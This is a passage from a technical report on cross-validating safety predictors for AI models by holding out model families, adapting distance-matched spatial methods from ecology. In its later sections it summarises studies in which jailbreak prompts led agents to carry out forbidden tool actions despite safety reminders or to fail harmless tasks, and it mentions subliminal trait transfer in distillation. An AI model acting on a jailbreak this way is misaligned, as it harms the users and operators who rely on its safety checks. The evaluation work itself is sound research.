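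Ploton and colleagues' data fit this reading. When they repeated their test with buffers of different sizes, R² fell from 0.50 without a buffer to about 0.15 at 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km. So 0.53 is about right for forest next to an inventoried square but far too high for forest 100 km away. The R² for the whole region depends on how much of it lies at each distance from the inventoried squares.

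Collections of safety-tested models usually resemble the clustered design, with many models from a few popular families. In both camps' simulations of that design, random folds gave overly optimistic estimates. The camps still disagree about how much to correct those estimates.

### Matching the distances

The proposed resolution is to make the test as hard as the predictor's actual job, rather than to seek independence. In *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation*, Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022) tried to do this by using the distance to the nearest training site as a measure of difficulty. They compared the distribution of this distance across all locations on the map with its distribution across test sites during cross-validation. If the two distributions agree, the test has the right mixture of easy and hard cases.

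The original algorithm holds out one site at a time. It starts with all the other sites in training and compares the two distributions at each distance. If half of the locations on the map have a training site within 20 km, but 90 percent of the test sites do, the test is too easy at that distance. The algorithm then deletes training sites around some of the test sites until the shares agree. One implementation, *spatial_nndm_cv*, lets the user set a minimum share of the data that must stay in training. It stops deleting at that limit, even if the test is still too easy.

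This requires fitting the predictor once for every site, which is slow for large data sets. *kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces a version with k folds.

1. Calculate the distance from each prediction location to its nearest training site, and from each training site to the nearest other training site.
2. Test whether the training sites lie closer to one another than the prediction locations lie to them. If they do not, use random folds and stop.
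3. Otherwise, group the training sites into q clusters by their coordinates. Do this for up to 100 values of q, from k clusters up to one cluster per site.
4. For each q, merge the clusters into k folds, placing neighbouring clusters in different folds. A small q gives large, well-separated folds, and a large q gives folds that are close to random.
5. For each set of folds, find the distance from every test site to the nearest site outside its own fold, and compare these distances with those of the prediction locations.
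6. Keep the set of folds with the closest match.

The comparison in step 5 uses the Wasserstein statistic:

W = ∫ |G_cv(r) − G_pred(r)| dr

G_cv(r) is the share of test sites with a training site within distance r, and G_pred(r) is the share of prediction locations with a training site within that distance. W is the area between the two curves and is zero when they coincide. Meyer, Milà and colleagues pool the predictions from every fold before calculating a score, instead of averaging one score per fold, because the curves match only for all the folds together (*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, 2024).

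*Nearest neighbor distance matching Cross-validation in CAST* (Milà, 2026) applies both versions to weather and pollution stations in Spain. The 195 temperature stations are spread across the country, so matching barely changes R², which is 0.90 with random folds and 0.91 with matched ones. The 124 stations for fine-particle pollution are concentrated in a few areas, and matching lowers R² from 0.34 to 0.20. The version that holds out one station at a time removes only about four neighbouring stations per test on average, yet R² falls by a similar amount, from 0.35 to 0.19, so much of the apparent accuracy came from a few close neighbours.

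Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues ran simulations on an invented map of the Iberian Peninsula and found that matched folds estimated accuracy reasonably well for evenly spread, random and clustered sites. They also kept the poorly matched folds that the algorithm would normally discard, and found that the error in the accuracy estimate grew with W. W explained 60 to 73 percent of the variation in that error, depending on the measure of accuracy. A researcher can therefore report W as a rough warning when the data don't allow a good match.

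Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer later repeated the Amazon simulation with four sampling designs, ranging from randomly placed training sites to training sites all in one region and predictions all in another. Matched folds gave reliable estimates for the first three designs, but both matched folds and ordinary spatial blocks gave estimates that were too optimistic for the fourth. The new region contained conditions that no training site had, so no split of the training sites could reproduce them.

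### Applying the method to AI models

To match its split to future models, a team first lists the releases it expects to screen. It can start with the models it received over the past six months and adjust for announced releases. For each model on the list, the team then finds the closest model it has already tested. The simplest scale for measuring this distance has three values: 1 for another version of a tested checkpoint, 2 for a new checkpoint from a tested family, and 3 for a model with no tested relative.

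A hypothetical team has tested 24 models from six families. Each family has two checkpoints, each in a 16-bit and a 4-bit version. The team expects 20 releases, with 4 at distance 1, 10 at distance 2 and 6 at distance 3. The table compares these expected releases with three ways of splitting the 24 models.

| | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected releases | 20% | 50% | 30% | – |
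| Hold out one version | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.1 |
| Hold out one checkpoint | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Hold out one family | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.9 |

For the family split, W is 0.9, the sum of the gaps at distance 1 (0 against 20 percent) and distance 2 (0 against 70 percent). Holding out checkpoints comes closest of the three splits, but it does not test the predictor on models with no relative, which will make up 30 percent of releases.

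A mixed split matches better. The team could hold out two families whole, three families one checkpoint at a time, and the last family one version at a time. The shares would then be 17, 50 and 33 percent, and W would fall to 0.07. But with so few families, the result would depend heavily on which two the team held out whole. It is safer to run all three splits on all 24 models and weight the results by the expected shares. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer list matched folds and such weighting as the two ways to adapt validation to the prediction domain. Weighting uses every family at every distance and keeps the separate results visible.

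Grouping the first two distances together leaves 70 percent of future models with a known relative and 30 percent from new families. Suppose that the predictor misses 5 percent of unsafe cases when a relative is in the training set and 25 percent when the whole family is held out. If unsafe cases are equally common in both groups, the overall miss rate is

0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 25% = 3.5% + 7.5% = 11%

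A split that always leaves a relative in training would give an estimate of 5 percent, less than half the rate the team will experience, while one that holds out every family would give 25 percent, more than double that rate.

A miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that a predictor misses, so each group's miss rate must be weighted by that group's share of all unsafe cases. If unsafe cases are twice as common among models from new families as among other models, the new families account for 46 percent of unsafe cases, and the overall miss rate rises to 14 percent. If they are half as common, it falls to 8.5 percent. False alarm rates must be weighted by shares of safe cases. AUROC cannot be averaged this way because it also compares unsafe cases in one group with safe cases in the other.

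The team's forecast may also be wrong. If unsafe cases are again equally common in new and known families, each additional 10 percentage points of models from new families adds 2 points to the miss rate. The miss rate would be 7 percent if new families made up a tenth of releases and 15 percent if they made up half. A developer who publishes a predictor for others to use knows even less about the mix of models it will be applied to. They should report the miss rates for known families (5 percent) and new families (25 percent) separately so that users can apply their own weights.

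The separate figures can also change how the team uses the predictor. New families account for 7.5 of the 11 points, or about two thirds of the missed cases. If the team ran the full test on every model from a new family and used the predictor only for the rest, the predictor's misses would drop to 3.5 percent of all unsafe cases. This would require running the full test on 30 percent of releases.

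### Where the analogy is weak

AI models have no agreed coordinates, unlike sites on a map. The three-step scale above arbitrarily treats the move from a known checkpoint to its sibling as equal to the move from a sibling to an unknown family, and a different spacing would change W. A model distilled from one family into the weights of another has two plausible positions. Lineage, behaviour and internal activations each give a different distance, so a split that matches future models on one may not match them on another. Ecologists also have less experience with this situation, and Milà describes the versions of the algorithms that match distances between features, rather than between places, as experimental.

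Future model families also rule out the probability sampling that Wadoux and colleagues prefer, because a family that nobody has trained has no chance of being selected. A map of the Amazon doesn't have this problem, since every location on it already exists and a surveyor with enough money could visit any of them.

A platform that hosts open models could measure a predictor's accuracy on existing models by drawing a few hundred at random from those it lists, running the full safety test on them, and comparing the results with the predictor's output. Relatives in the training set would not bias this estimate, for the same reason that nearby training sites do not bias a map survey based on a random sample. A simple random draw would consist mostly of derivatives of the most popular families, such as Qwen. Drawing a set number from each family and weighting the results by family size would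 give better information about small families. The estimate would apply to the platform's list on the day of the draw, and would become less relevant as new families were added.

Holding out known families is the closest available substitute for testing on future ones, but known families may resemble one another more than they resemble future families. If so, the true miss rate on new families would be above 25 percent, as in the fourth Amazon design, where even matched folds were too optimistic. Roberts and colleagues add that blocking cannot account for a change in the relationships themselves, such as a new training method that alters what a given activation pattern implies about safety. As each new model arrives, the team can check whether it differs too much from the tested ones for the predictor to be trusted.

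## Deciding which models count as related

A team has to decide which models are related before it can hold out a family or measure how far a new model is from the tested ones. Most open chat models are related to other models in several ways. A model may get its starting weights from one company's model and its training examples from another's, and someone may then compress it with the same method as many otherwise unrelated models. A predictor can exploit each of these connections, and a split that removes one may leave the others intact.

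### Seven kinds of dependence

Models are most closely related when one inherits the other's weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it starts from another model's weights, which are then trained further, quantized or merged; reusing an architecture or code is not enough. A probe fitted on the parent may still work on the derivative, and a predictor that scores whole models can do well by repeating the parent's score. The parent is usually listed in the base-model entry of the model card, the page that describes a published model. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses about 3.02 million recorded parent–child links among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Laufer and colleagues found that model cards tend to get shorter from parent to child and rely more on templates and automatically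 generated text, so these records are often less detailed for later descendants.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, so the result has several parents. If those parents are in the training set, a predictor can estimate the merged model's safety by averaging their scores. Some model cards list every parent, but many are incomplete. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) sorts 143 models of the Qwen2.5-7B family into fine-tuned, merged and "other", and "other" includes models with missing lineage information. Merges also turn a family tree into a network. In a tree, each model has at most one parent, so 1.86 million models could have at most 1.86 million links, but 3.02 million are on record. Averaging requires weights with the same layout and works best when the parents share a base model, so most merges stay within one family.

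A distilled model, or student, may share none of its teacher's weights but still inherit its phrasing, style of reasoning and way of refusing, all of which a predictor can pick up. Removing every explicit trace of a trait from the teacher's outputs may not stop the student from inheriting it. In experiments on subliminal learning, which *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarizes, researchers tell a teacher to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers can come to prefer cats as well. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that it does not require shared initial weights, training data, size or architecture. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) instead attributes it to LoRA, a form of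 fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. If that is right, students should be less susceptible when all their weights are trained. The best record of distillation is the developer's technical report, but there is no record when a developer trains on another company's model without disclosing it.

Shared pretraining data can make models respond alike even when different organizations trained them from scratch. A predictor could pick up prompt continuations that these models have in common, or the effect of harmful material in a collection that several of them were trained on. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, compared models by their outputs and found that three separately trained families, OPT, Pythia and Falcon, did not separate cleanly. They note that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were each trained on a version of Common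 Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Technical reports sometimes name the training data, but developers of closed models rarely do. Nearly every large language model is trained on web text, so shared data is useful for grouping only if it is defined more narrowly, for example as training on the same named collection.

The architecture is the size and arrangement of a network's layers, and the tokenizer is the program that cuts text into the units the network reads. Both affect numbers that a predictor may use, such as the length of the activation vectors or the probability a model assigns to a sentence. A shared architecture or tokenizer is the easiest relation to look up, because open models come with configuration and tokenizer files. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Among 349 models, this agreement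 rate was higher by 0.076 for pairs with the same architecture, compared with a rate of 0.127 expected from random choice. Some of this increase may come from inherited weights, because models with the same architecture often share a base model. More accurate models also made more similar errors, and lineage records would not show this similarity.

Post-training covers the stages after pretraining, including the examples and feedback that teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. A developer may apply much the same recipe to several base models, so a predictor can learn that developer's standard refusals or usual level of caution. Few developers publish the whole recipe, so evaluators have to group models by developer instead. This works poorly if a developer changes its recipe, or if two developers use the same public data set of refusals.

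Heavy post-training can also hide a model's ancestry. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, compared models by their one-word answers to requests such as naming a random colour. NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a documented Llama derivative, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. Bruckner attributes this to heavy post-training overwriting the model's inherited response patterns.

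A shared quantization scheme links models that may have nothing else in common. If one method damages refusals in a characteristic way, a predictor can learn this from the compressed copies of one family and apply it to another. Yax and colleagues compared Qwen1.5 chat models with their compressed copies. The 8-bit copies made with the GPTQ method answered most like the originals, followed closely by the 4-bit GPTQ copies. Copies made with another 4-bit method, AWQ, differed much more. Compression changed the answers of larger models less. A predictor given only the scheme and the model's size could therefore estimate how much a copy's answers differed from the original's. File names and configuration files usually give the method and number of bits, but Qwen's developers did not publish the other quantization settings.

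### Six models and three ways to group them

The following six models come from five developers and descend from four sets of base weights. In the last column, two models are in the same group if they share a developer or base weights.

| Model | Developer | Base weights | Either relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | Llama | Group 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek | Llama | Group 1 |
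| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Alibaba | Qwen | Group 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek | Qwen | Group 1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral AI | Mistral | Group 2 |
| Phi-2 | Microsoft | Phi | Group 3 |

Grouping by developer gives five groups. When DeepSeek's two models form the test set, a Llama and a Qwen model with related weights stay in the training set, so a predictor can rely on traits the test models inherited. Grouping by base weights gives four groups. When the two Llama-based models form the test set, DeepSeek's Qwen-based model stays in the training set, although DeepSeek trained it on the same samples as one of the test models.

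If models count as related when they share a developer or base weights, the six models form three groups. One group contains four models: the Llama and Qwen chat models and two DeepSeek models. The Llama and Qwen models share neither a developer nor base weights, but each shares base weights with a different DeepSeek model, and the DeepSeek models share a developer. Holding this group out leaves only Mistral and Phi-2 for fitting the predictor.

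Suppose the team adds a 4-bit GPTQ copy of each of its six models and also counts a shared quantization scheme as a relation. Each copy is then related to its original by weights and to the other five copies by scheme, so all twelve models form a single group, leaving no separate group for validation. The same happens in large collections, where a few popular base models, teachers and compression methods connect almost all the models.

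The team can instead test the relations one at a time by holding out each developer in turn, then each set of base weights, then each quantization scheme, and reporting a separate error for each relation. If the error rises only when the team holds out base weights, the predictor was probably relying on inherited weights. But each split leaves the other relations in place, so a low error on all three does not show that the predictor would work on a model with no relatives. Among the original six, only Mistral and Phi-2 have no relative by developer or base weights, and two models are too few to show whether it would.

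### A held-out developer with relatives still in training

Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) show in *LLMTrace* that grouping models by developer can easily miss a relation between them. They collected English and Russian texts by people and 38 language models, and trained detectors to tell human writing from model writing. Like a safety predictor, such a detector must work on models it has never seen. In each of three experiments, they removed all of one developer's models from the training data, then tested the detector on a mix of human text and text from one of the removed models.

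The table gives the F1 score for AI-written text. This score combines the share of AI-written texts that the detector catches with the share of the texts it flags that are AI-written, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Developer held out | Test model | F1, full training data | F1, developer held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.839 | 0.828 |
| Mistral AI | Ministral-8B | 0.811 | 0.809 |
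| Meta | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.872 | 0.877 |

The score never fell by 1.5 points or more, and it rose slightly for Llama. Tolstykh and colleagues conclude that the detector had learned general signs of AI writing rather than traits of particular families.

The DeepSeek result is weak evidence for that conclusion. Its test model is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further, and the corpus also contains text from four of Alibaba's Qwen models: Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. Tolstykh and colleagues removed models by developer and treated DeepSeek as an independent lineage. They do not mention removing the Qwen text, so it almost certainly stayed in the training data. The test model is also the only DeepSeek model on their list of generators, so holding out the "family" removed just one model.

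A similar question arises in the Llama experiment, whose corpus includes Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B. NVIDIA made this model from a Llama model, so a rule based on the developer's name would leave its text in training. It is unclear whether Tolstykh and colleagues counted it as a Llama.

None of this proves that the detector depends on relatives. Repeating the DeepSeek experiment without any Qwen text would show whether it does, and would take one more training run. Another test in the same study gives some reason for caution, because the fully trained version of this detector had an AUROC of only 0.63 on MAGE, an older collection of human and AI writing, while detectors trained on MAGE reached 0.99. But MAGE also has different topics and human writers, so unfamiliar model families may account for only part of the drop.

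### Estimating relatedness from answers

When records are missing, researchers can estimate relatedness by comparing how models answer the same prompts. Helm and colleagues use a distance based on such comparisons to predict jailbreak susceptibility, but it can also suggest which models are related.

PhyloLM adapts a measure that geneticists use to compare populations. Yax and colleagues took lines from collections of mathematical text and computer code, cut each line off partway, and had every model continue it 32 times. They kept only the first four characters of each continuation, because models with different tokenizers may split the same word differently. For models A and B, the similarity is

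S(A, B) = Σ P_A(c | p) P_B(c | p) / √[Σ P_A(c | p)² × Σ P_B(c | p)²]

Here P_A(c | p) is the share of model A's samples in which continuation c follows prompt p, and each sum runs over all prompts and continuations. The distance is D = −log S. For example, with a single prompt, model A might produce "vote" in 75 percent of samples and "comm" in 25 percent, while model B produces each half the time. The numerator is 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5, and the denominator is √(0.625 × 0.5) = 0.559. The similarity S is 0.89, and the distance is 0.11. Two models with identical shares would have a distance of zero.

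With 128 prompts, the method needs 4,096 short queries per model. Yax and colleagues applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models and drew family trees from the distances. The open Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear clusters. They ran a stricter test on five descendants of Mistral 7B whose developers had disclosed their ancestry. The mathematical prompts produced the correct tree, while the code prompts produced the correct branches but the wrong root.

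Prompt format can affect how similar two models appear more than their ancestry does. Many closed models accept only chat messages, and the service adds hidden markers around the text. Mistral 7B in this chat format did not appear close to the same model continuing plain text, so Yax and colleagues had to draw separate trees for the two kinds of access. A team that tested open models with plain text and closed models through chat could mistake one model for two unrelated ones.

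Changing the sampling settings can also shift a model's answers as much as switching to another model. *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this shift for temperature, which controls the randomness of the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a model by 0.975 on average, while the average distance between two models of the same family was 0.943. Lowering it to 0.7 moved a model by 0.992, slightly more than the average distance between models of different families. To account for this, the method collects reference answers from each known model at several settings and samples each prompt repeatedly. It matched answers to the correct one of 115 known models 81 percent of the time, or 90 percent with a trained classifier.

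This accuracy does not carry over to models outside the reference collection, the ones that matter for claims about new families. Hu and colleagues set a distance threshold loose enough to accept 95 percent of known models, but it also accepted 83.5 percent of unknown models, wrongly matching each to one in the collection. Adding a trained filter reduced that share to 52 percent. A team that assigns every undocumented model to its nearest known family will therefore put many new models in the wrong family.

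Bruckner measured more directly how well behaviour reveals the family of an unfamiliar model. He put ten requests for one-word answers to 165 models in four languages, usually 30 times each, for about $34 in total. When he assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour, he was right 59.5 percent of the time, against 18.4 percent by chance. Parikh's 96 percent, by contrast, came from recognizing models whose earlier answers were on file.

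Close neighbours were also more informative than whole clusters. When Bruckner cut his tree into 19 groups, their agreement with the documented families was 0.023, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was low partly because the family labels included a catch-all category of 17 models from unrelated developers. Even so, a team would do better to use fingerprints to flag suspicious pairs than to define families by automatic clustering.

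One of his flagged pairs was a large open Qwen3 model and Palmyra X5, which the software company Writer markets as its own model. The distance between them was 0.141, while the typical distance was 0.140 between two samples from the same model and 0.463 between different models. *LLM DNA* (2025), which compared the behaviour of 305 models, also reports finding previously undocumented relationships.

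Hu and colleagues warn that similar responses alone do not establish copied weights, common training data or shared ancestry. Two models may answer alike because they were trained on the same web pages or learned from the same teacher model. Hu and colleagues call for documents or a comparison of the weights before anyone makes a serious accusation. Methods for reconstructing the order of descent are at an early stage. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tests one on five trees of seven or nine models each, much smaller than the family of 147 that Laufer and colleagues traced for Granite.

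Grouping two models for validation requires less proof than claiming that one was derived from the other. If Palmyra X5 answers like a Qwen model, a predictor can exploit the resemblance whatever its cause, so it is safer to keep the two on the same side of the split. Grouping them wrongly loses some training data, but separating them wrongly can inflate the predictor's score. A team that groups every similar pair will soon have one giant group, however, so it needs to set a distance threshold before it sees the predictor's results.

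The fingerprint prompts should be unrelated to safety. If a team grouped models by how they answer harmful requests, each group would contain models with similar safety scores. Holding out the unsafe group would leave only safe models to learn from, so the predictor would look worse than it is. Prompts based on mathematical text or random colours avoid most of this problem. For the few models whose family is still uncertain, the team can run the validation once with each plausible label and report both results if they differ.

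## Building the folds and fitting inside them

Once a team has decided which models are related, it can hold out one family at a time and fit its predictor on the rest. The held-out family needs to be kept out of every step that learns from data, not just the final fit. These steps include rescaling activations, picking a layer and setting the alarm threshold. If the family influences any of them, the predictor has already adapted to that family, and the test score will overstate how well the predictor works on new ones.

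### The procedure in order

Nested grouped cross-validation repeats all these steps in every round. In the pseudocode below, a setting is one combination of features, layer and tuning values, such as the penalty on large weights.

```
give every row a family label

for each family F:
    train = all rows outside F

    for each setting S:
        for each family G in train:
            using only the rows of train outside G:
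                calculate the scaling, select features, fit with S
            predict the rows of G
        rate S by its predictions for all the families G

    keep the best setting S
    choose the threshold from S's predictions for the families G
    redo the scaling, feature selection and fit with S on all of train
    predict the rows of F once and record the score
```

The inner loop is used to make choices, and the outer loop measures how well those choices work. The threshold is set using predictions for families that the inner predictor was not trained on, because setting it on the predictor's own training rows would give an overly optimistic estimate of performance.

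It is easy to leave feature selection outside the cross-validation loop by mistake. A researcher might select the 50 activation dimensions, out of several thousand, that correlate best with safety across the whole data set before starting cross-validation. Some of those dimensions would be selected because they correlated with safety in the family that later becomes the test set. The guide to SIAMCAT, a software package for microbiome data, recommends repeating feature selection within each training fold if the selection uses the outcome.

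Models differ in depth, so candidate layers should be expressed as relative depths. Layer 31 is near the end of a 32-layer model but only about halfway through a 64-layer one.

Baygin and colleagues give the number of fits as K_o(K_i|Λ| + 1), where K_o and K_i are the numbers of outer and inner folds and |Λ| is the number of settings. With one fold per family, six families and 20 settings require 6 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 606 fits. That is quick for a linear probe but takes a lot of compute for a classifier that is itself a language model. A team that fixes every choice in advance can skip the inner loop.

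### Why the tuning loop must also split by family

If the inner loop splits rows at random, it will favour predictors that rely on family identity, like the family-average predictor in the earlier example. The outer loop will then accurately measure the chosen predictor's large error on new families, but the team will already have discarded a better one.

In *A generalizable 29-mRNA neural-network classifier for acute bacterial and viral infections*, Mayhew, Buturovic and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of inner split on real data. Their classifier uses the activity of 29 genes in a patient's blood to distinguish bacterial infections, viral infections and other inflammation. They divided 1,069 samples from 18 clinical studies into three outer folds, keeping each study whole. In each round, they tuned classifiers on two folds and tested them on the third. They tuned once with ordinary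 five-fold cross-validation, which scattered each study's samples across the inner folds, and once by leaving out one study at a time.

They then took the 50 top-ranked classifiers from each method and compared their tuning scores with their scores on the outer studies. Each score was the average of three AUROCs, one for each diagnosis against the other two. With ordinary folds, scores fell sharply on the outer studies, where some of the top-ranked classifiers did worse than guessing. The drop was much smaller with leave-one-study-out tuning, and in most cases the classifiers it chose also did better on the outer studies than those chosen with ordinary folds.

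The makeup of the 18 studies helps explain the sharp drop. Eleven of them contained only one diagnosis, and those eleven supplied 666 of the 1,069 samples. A classifier that identified which study a sample came from could often predict the diagnosis without learning anything about infection.

Mayhew and colleagues chose their final model by leaving out one of the 18 studies at a time. The chosen neural network separated bacterial cases from the rest with an AUROC of 0.92. On 109 new intensive-care patients at Stanford, the unchanged network scored 0.86 (95 percent interval 0.77 to 0.93). It scored 0.92 among patients who enrolled within 36 hours of admission, the group they designed the test for.

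As with the peptides, the kind of split can also change which method performs best. Simulations by Bernau and colleagues (2014), included in material from the National Academies, measured accuracy with the C-index, a measure related to AUROC that is used for survival times. The C-index averaged about 0.8 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.55 in validation across studies, and the two approaches ranked the methods differently.

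The winning score is still biased when the inner folds are grouped, because the best of many settings owes part of its score to luck. In *Optimization of Genomic Classifiers for Clinical Deployment*, Mayhew, Tran and colleagues (2020) used the same 29 genes to predict death within 30 days. They tuned on 33 studies split into five folds, keeping each study within one fold, and tested each winner on four other studies. The table shows their results for support vector machines, a common type of classifier.

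| Settings tried | AUROC in tuning | AUROC on the four other studies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.758 | 0.736 |
| 50 | 0.797 | 0.739 |
| 100 | 0.800 | 0.782 |
| 250 | 0.801 | 0.749 |
| 1,000 | 0.839 | 0.708 |

The search over 1,000 settings produced the best tuning score and the worst score on outside patients. Luck may not explain the whole 0.131 gap, since the outside patients were sicker (23 percent died, compared with 5 percent) and their samples came from a different instrument. But a setting with a lower tuning score reached 0.782 on those patients. Scores for boosted decision trees changed much less when the search grew from 50 settings to 25,000, with the tuning score rising from 0.880 to 0.889 and the outside score falling from 0.819 to 0.816. A team cannot know beforehand which case applies to it, so it should always report the outer score instead of the best inner score.

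The same company later turned the classifier into a product. In *Development of Machine Learning Classifiers for Blood-based Diagnosis and Prognosis*, Buturović, Mayhew and colleagues (2024) again tuned on five folds grouped by study, and also separated the data by instrument. About 98 percent of the training samples came from microarrays, while the validation samples came from other technologies, so a classifier that relied on quirks of microarrays would do badly in validation. A safety team could similarly tune across model families and validate on a quantization scheme absent from the training data.

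Buturović and colleagues then trained the final classifier on all the data, including the validation set, so that it would learn from the instrument hospitals would use. This left no data to test it on, as happens to any team that refits on all its model families after the last round. The outer scores measure the procedure that produced the predictor, and the team needs new families to test the predictor directly.

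### When every model answers the same prompts

When all the models answer the same prompts, grouping by family still leaves those prompts in both the training and test data. If one prompt draws harmful answers from most models, a predictor can learn this from the training families and flag the held-out family's answer to that prompt without using the content of the answer. This works on new models only if they answer the same prompts.

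A test on new models and new prompts has to hold out both at once. With six families and five groups of prompts, the data form a grid of 30 cells. One round looks like this:

| | Prompt groups 1 to 4 | Prompt group 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Families A to E | Training (20 cells) | Unused (5 cells) |
| Family F | Unused (4 cells) | Test (1 cell) |

If the cells are equal in size, the round trains on two thirds of the rows, tests on one thirtieth and discards the other 30 percent. Thirty rounds test every cell once. The inner loop must also hold out a family and a prompt group, which leaves 4 × 3 = 12 cells, or 40 percent of the rows, for each inner fit. With 20 settings, the number of fits rises from 606 to 30 × (20 × 20 + 1) = 12,030.

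After freezing the predictor for a round, the team can still score it on the nine unused cells, five with new prompts and known families and four with known prompts and a new family. Comparing these scores with the test cell's score shows whether new prompts or a new family hurts the predictor's performance more.

If a team will send every future model the same fixed set of prompts, holding out families is enough, because the prompts will never be new.

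Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, held out prompts but not models. They trained small classifiers to judge whether a model's answer is harmful, using 563,216 examples from 16 target models and 9,968 prompts. The same question can appear once for each model and again under several attack techniques, so they split the data into five folds and kept all rows with the same question in one fold. This prevents a classifier from scoring well by remembering a question. But all 16 models appear on both sides of every split, so the validation scores measure performance on new questions for known models.

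Jeon and colleagues also built a separate test set from two other benchmarks, which they describe as testing a shift to new models as well as new data. Two of its four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are among the 16 in the training data. The other two, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS 120B, come from OpenAI, which has three other models in the training data. On this set, the larger classifier missed 14.6 percent of harmful cases and the smaller one missed 42.2 percent. Either miss rate could be higher for a developer absent from the training data. Jeon and colleagues could test this with their existing data, because their 16 models come from six developers. Crossing the six developers with the five question folds would give a grid of 30 cells like the one above, though it would take 30 training runs instead of five.

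Even this stricter test would leave a connection through the labels. Seven automatic judges voted on whether each training answer was harmful, and five of them ran on models that are also targets, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. If a judge is less likely to mark answers in its own style as harmful, the labels contain a family effect that no split of the rows can remove.

### A layer chosen outside the folds

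Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, performed one step outside the folds, apparently without much harm. They gave eight language models office tasks to complete with software tools, added a jailbreak prompt, and then reminded the models to check for unsafe actions. Sometimes the model then completed the legitimate work. Sometimes it carried out the forbidden action anyway, or failed to finish a harmless task that it completed under a neutral reminder. To predict these outcomes, they copied the model's internal state at a single layer from a run with the safety reminder into a run with the neutral one, and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. They fitted a separate predictor for each model, held out one of 192 tasks at a time with all its variants, and calculated the scaling on the training tasks only.

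However, they had chosen the layer beforehand, as the one with the largest median effect in a scan of 100 pairs of runs per model. They acknowledge that this step was not nested in the folds. The choice used only effect sizes, not outcomes, which limits the leakage. The choice among the last layers also made little difference. Moving one layer earlier changed the AUROC by at most 0.027 in 23 comparisons, while moving back to three quarters of the model's depth lowered it by as much as 0.142. A nested search would probably have chosen one of the last few layers in every round. Picking the layer with the best AUROC on the same tasks would have caused more serious leakage.

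A more important limit is that they fitted and tested each predictor on a single model, so the results apply to new tasks but not to new models. The highest AUROCs among the models tested were 0.675, 0.777 and 0.702 for the three outcomes. Pooling the models would have created a different problem, because a predictor could have scored well just by identifying the model. Qwen3-14B carried out the forbidden action despite the reminder in 85.7 percent of cases, and Qwen3.6-27B did so in 1.0 percent.

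### Duplicates on both sides of the split

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five base models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Linear probes separated the two copies' activations almost perfectly. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. A probe separated these almost perfectly too, which casts doubt on whether the first result had anything to do with honesty.

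Part of the cause was leakage between the training and test sets. Zolfaghari averaged the activations over each answer, and short or formulaic answers sometimes produced identical vectors. Ordinary folds split some of these duplicates between the two sets, so the probe could match a test vector to an identical one from training. Zolfaghari confirmed this by comparing the vectors bit by bit, then kept each cluster of duplicates in a single fold.

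This closed the leak, but the control still scored between 0.99 and 1.00 in all five architectures. Fine-tuning on any data apparently leaves a trace that identifies the copy. The main result is therefore hard to interpret, because every "honest" vector comes from one copy and every "dishonest" vector from the other. The direction that separates the control copies has little overlap with the one that separates honest from dishonest vectors (average cosine similarity below 0.05), which is some evidence that the main probe detects more than the trace.

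Grouping the folds by question lowered the main probe's AUROC by less than 0.007 for most models, so shared questions explain little of the result. Grouping by copy is impossible when each class has only one copy. A proper test would need several honest and several dishonest copies, with one pair held out for testing. Zolfaghari trained three pairs from Gemma-2-2B with different random seeds, so a first step would be to fit a probe on two pairs and test it on the third.

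### One family per fold or several

Leaving out one family at a time keeps the training set as close as possible to the full data. Putting several families in each fold takes fewer fits, but each fit uses fewer families, so the score tends to understate the final predictor's performance. The table estimates the size of this effect using the formula for the expected error on a new family. It uses the earlier example of eight families of six models, with a family variance of 0.8 and a predictor that returns the average of its training data.

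| Families in training | Arrangement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Final predictor, fitted on everything | 1.10 |
| 7 | One family per fold | 1.12 |
| 6 | Two families per fold | 1.14 |
| 4 | Four families per fold | 1.21 |

Holding out two families per fold had almost no effect on performance here. Performance may drop more with each family removed from training if the predictor has to learn which activation patterns mean the same thing in different families.

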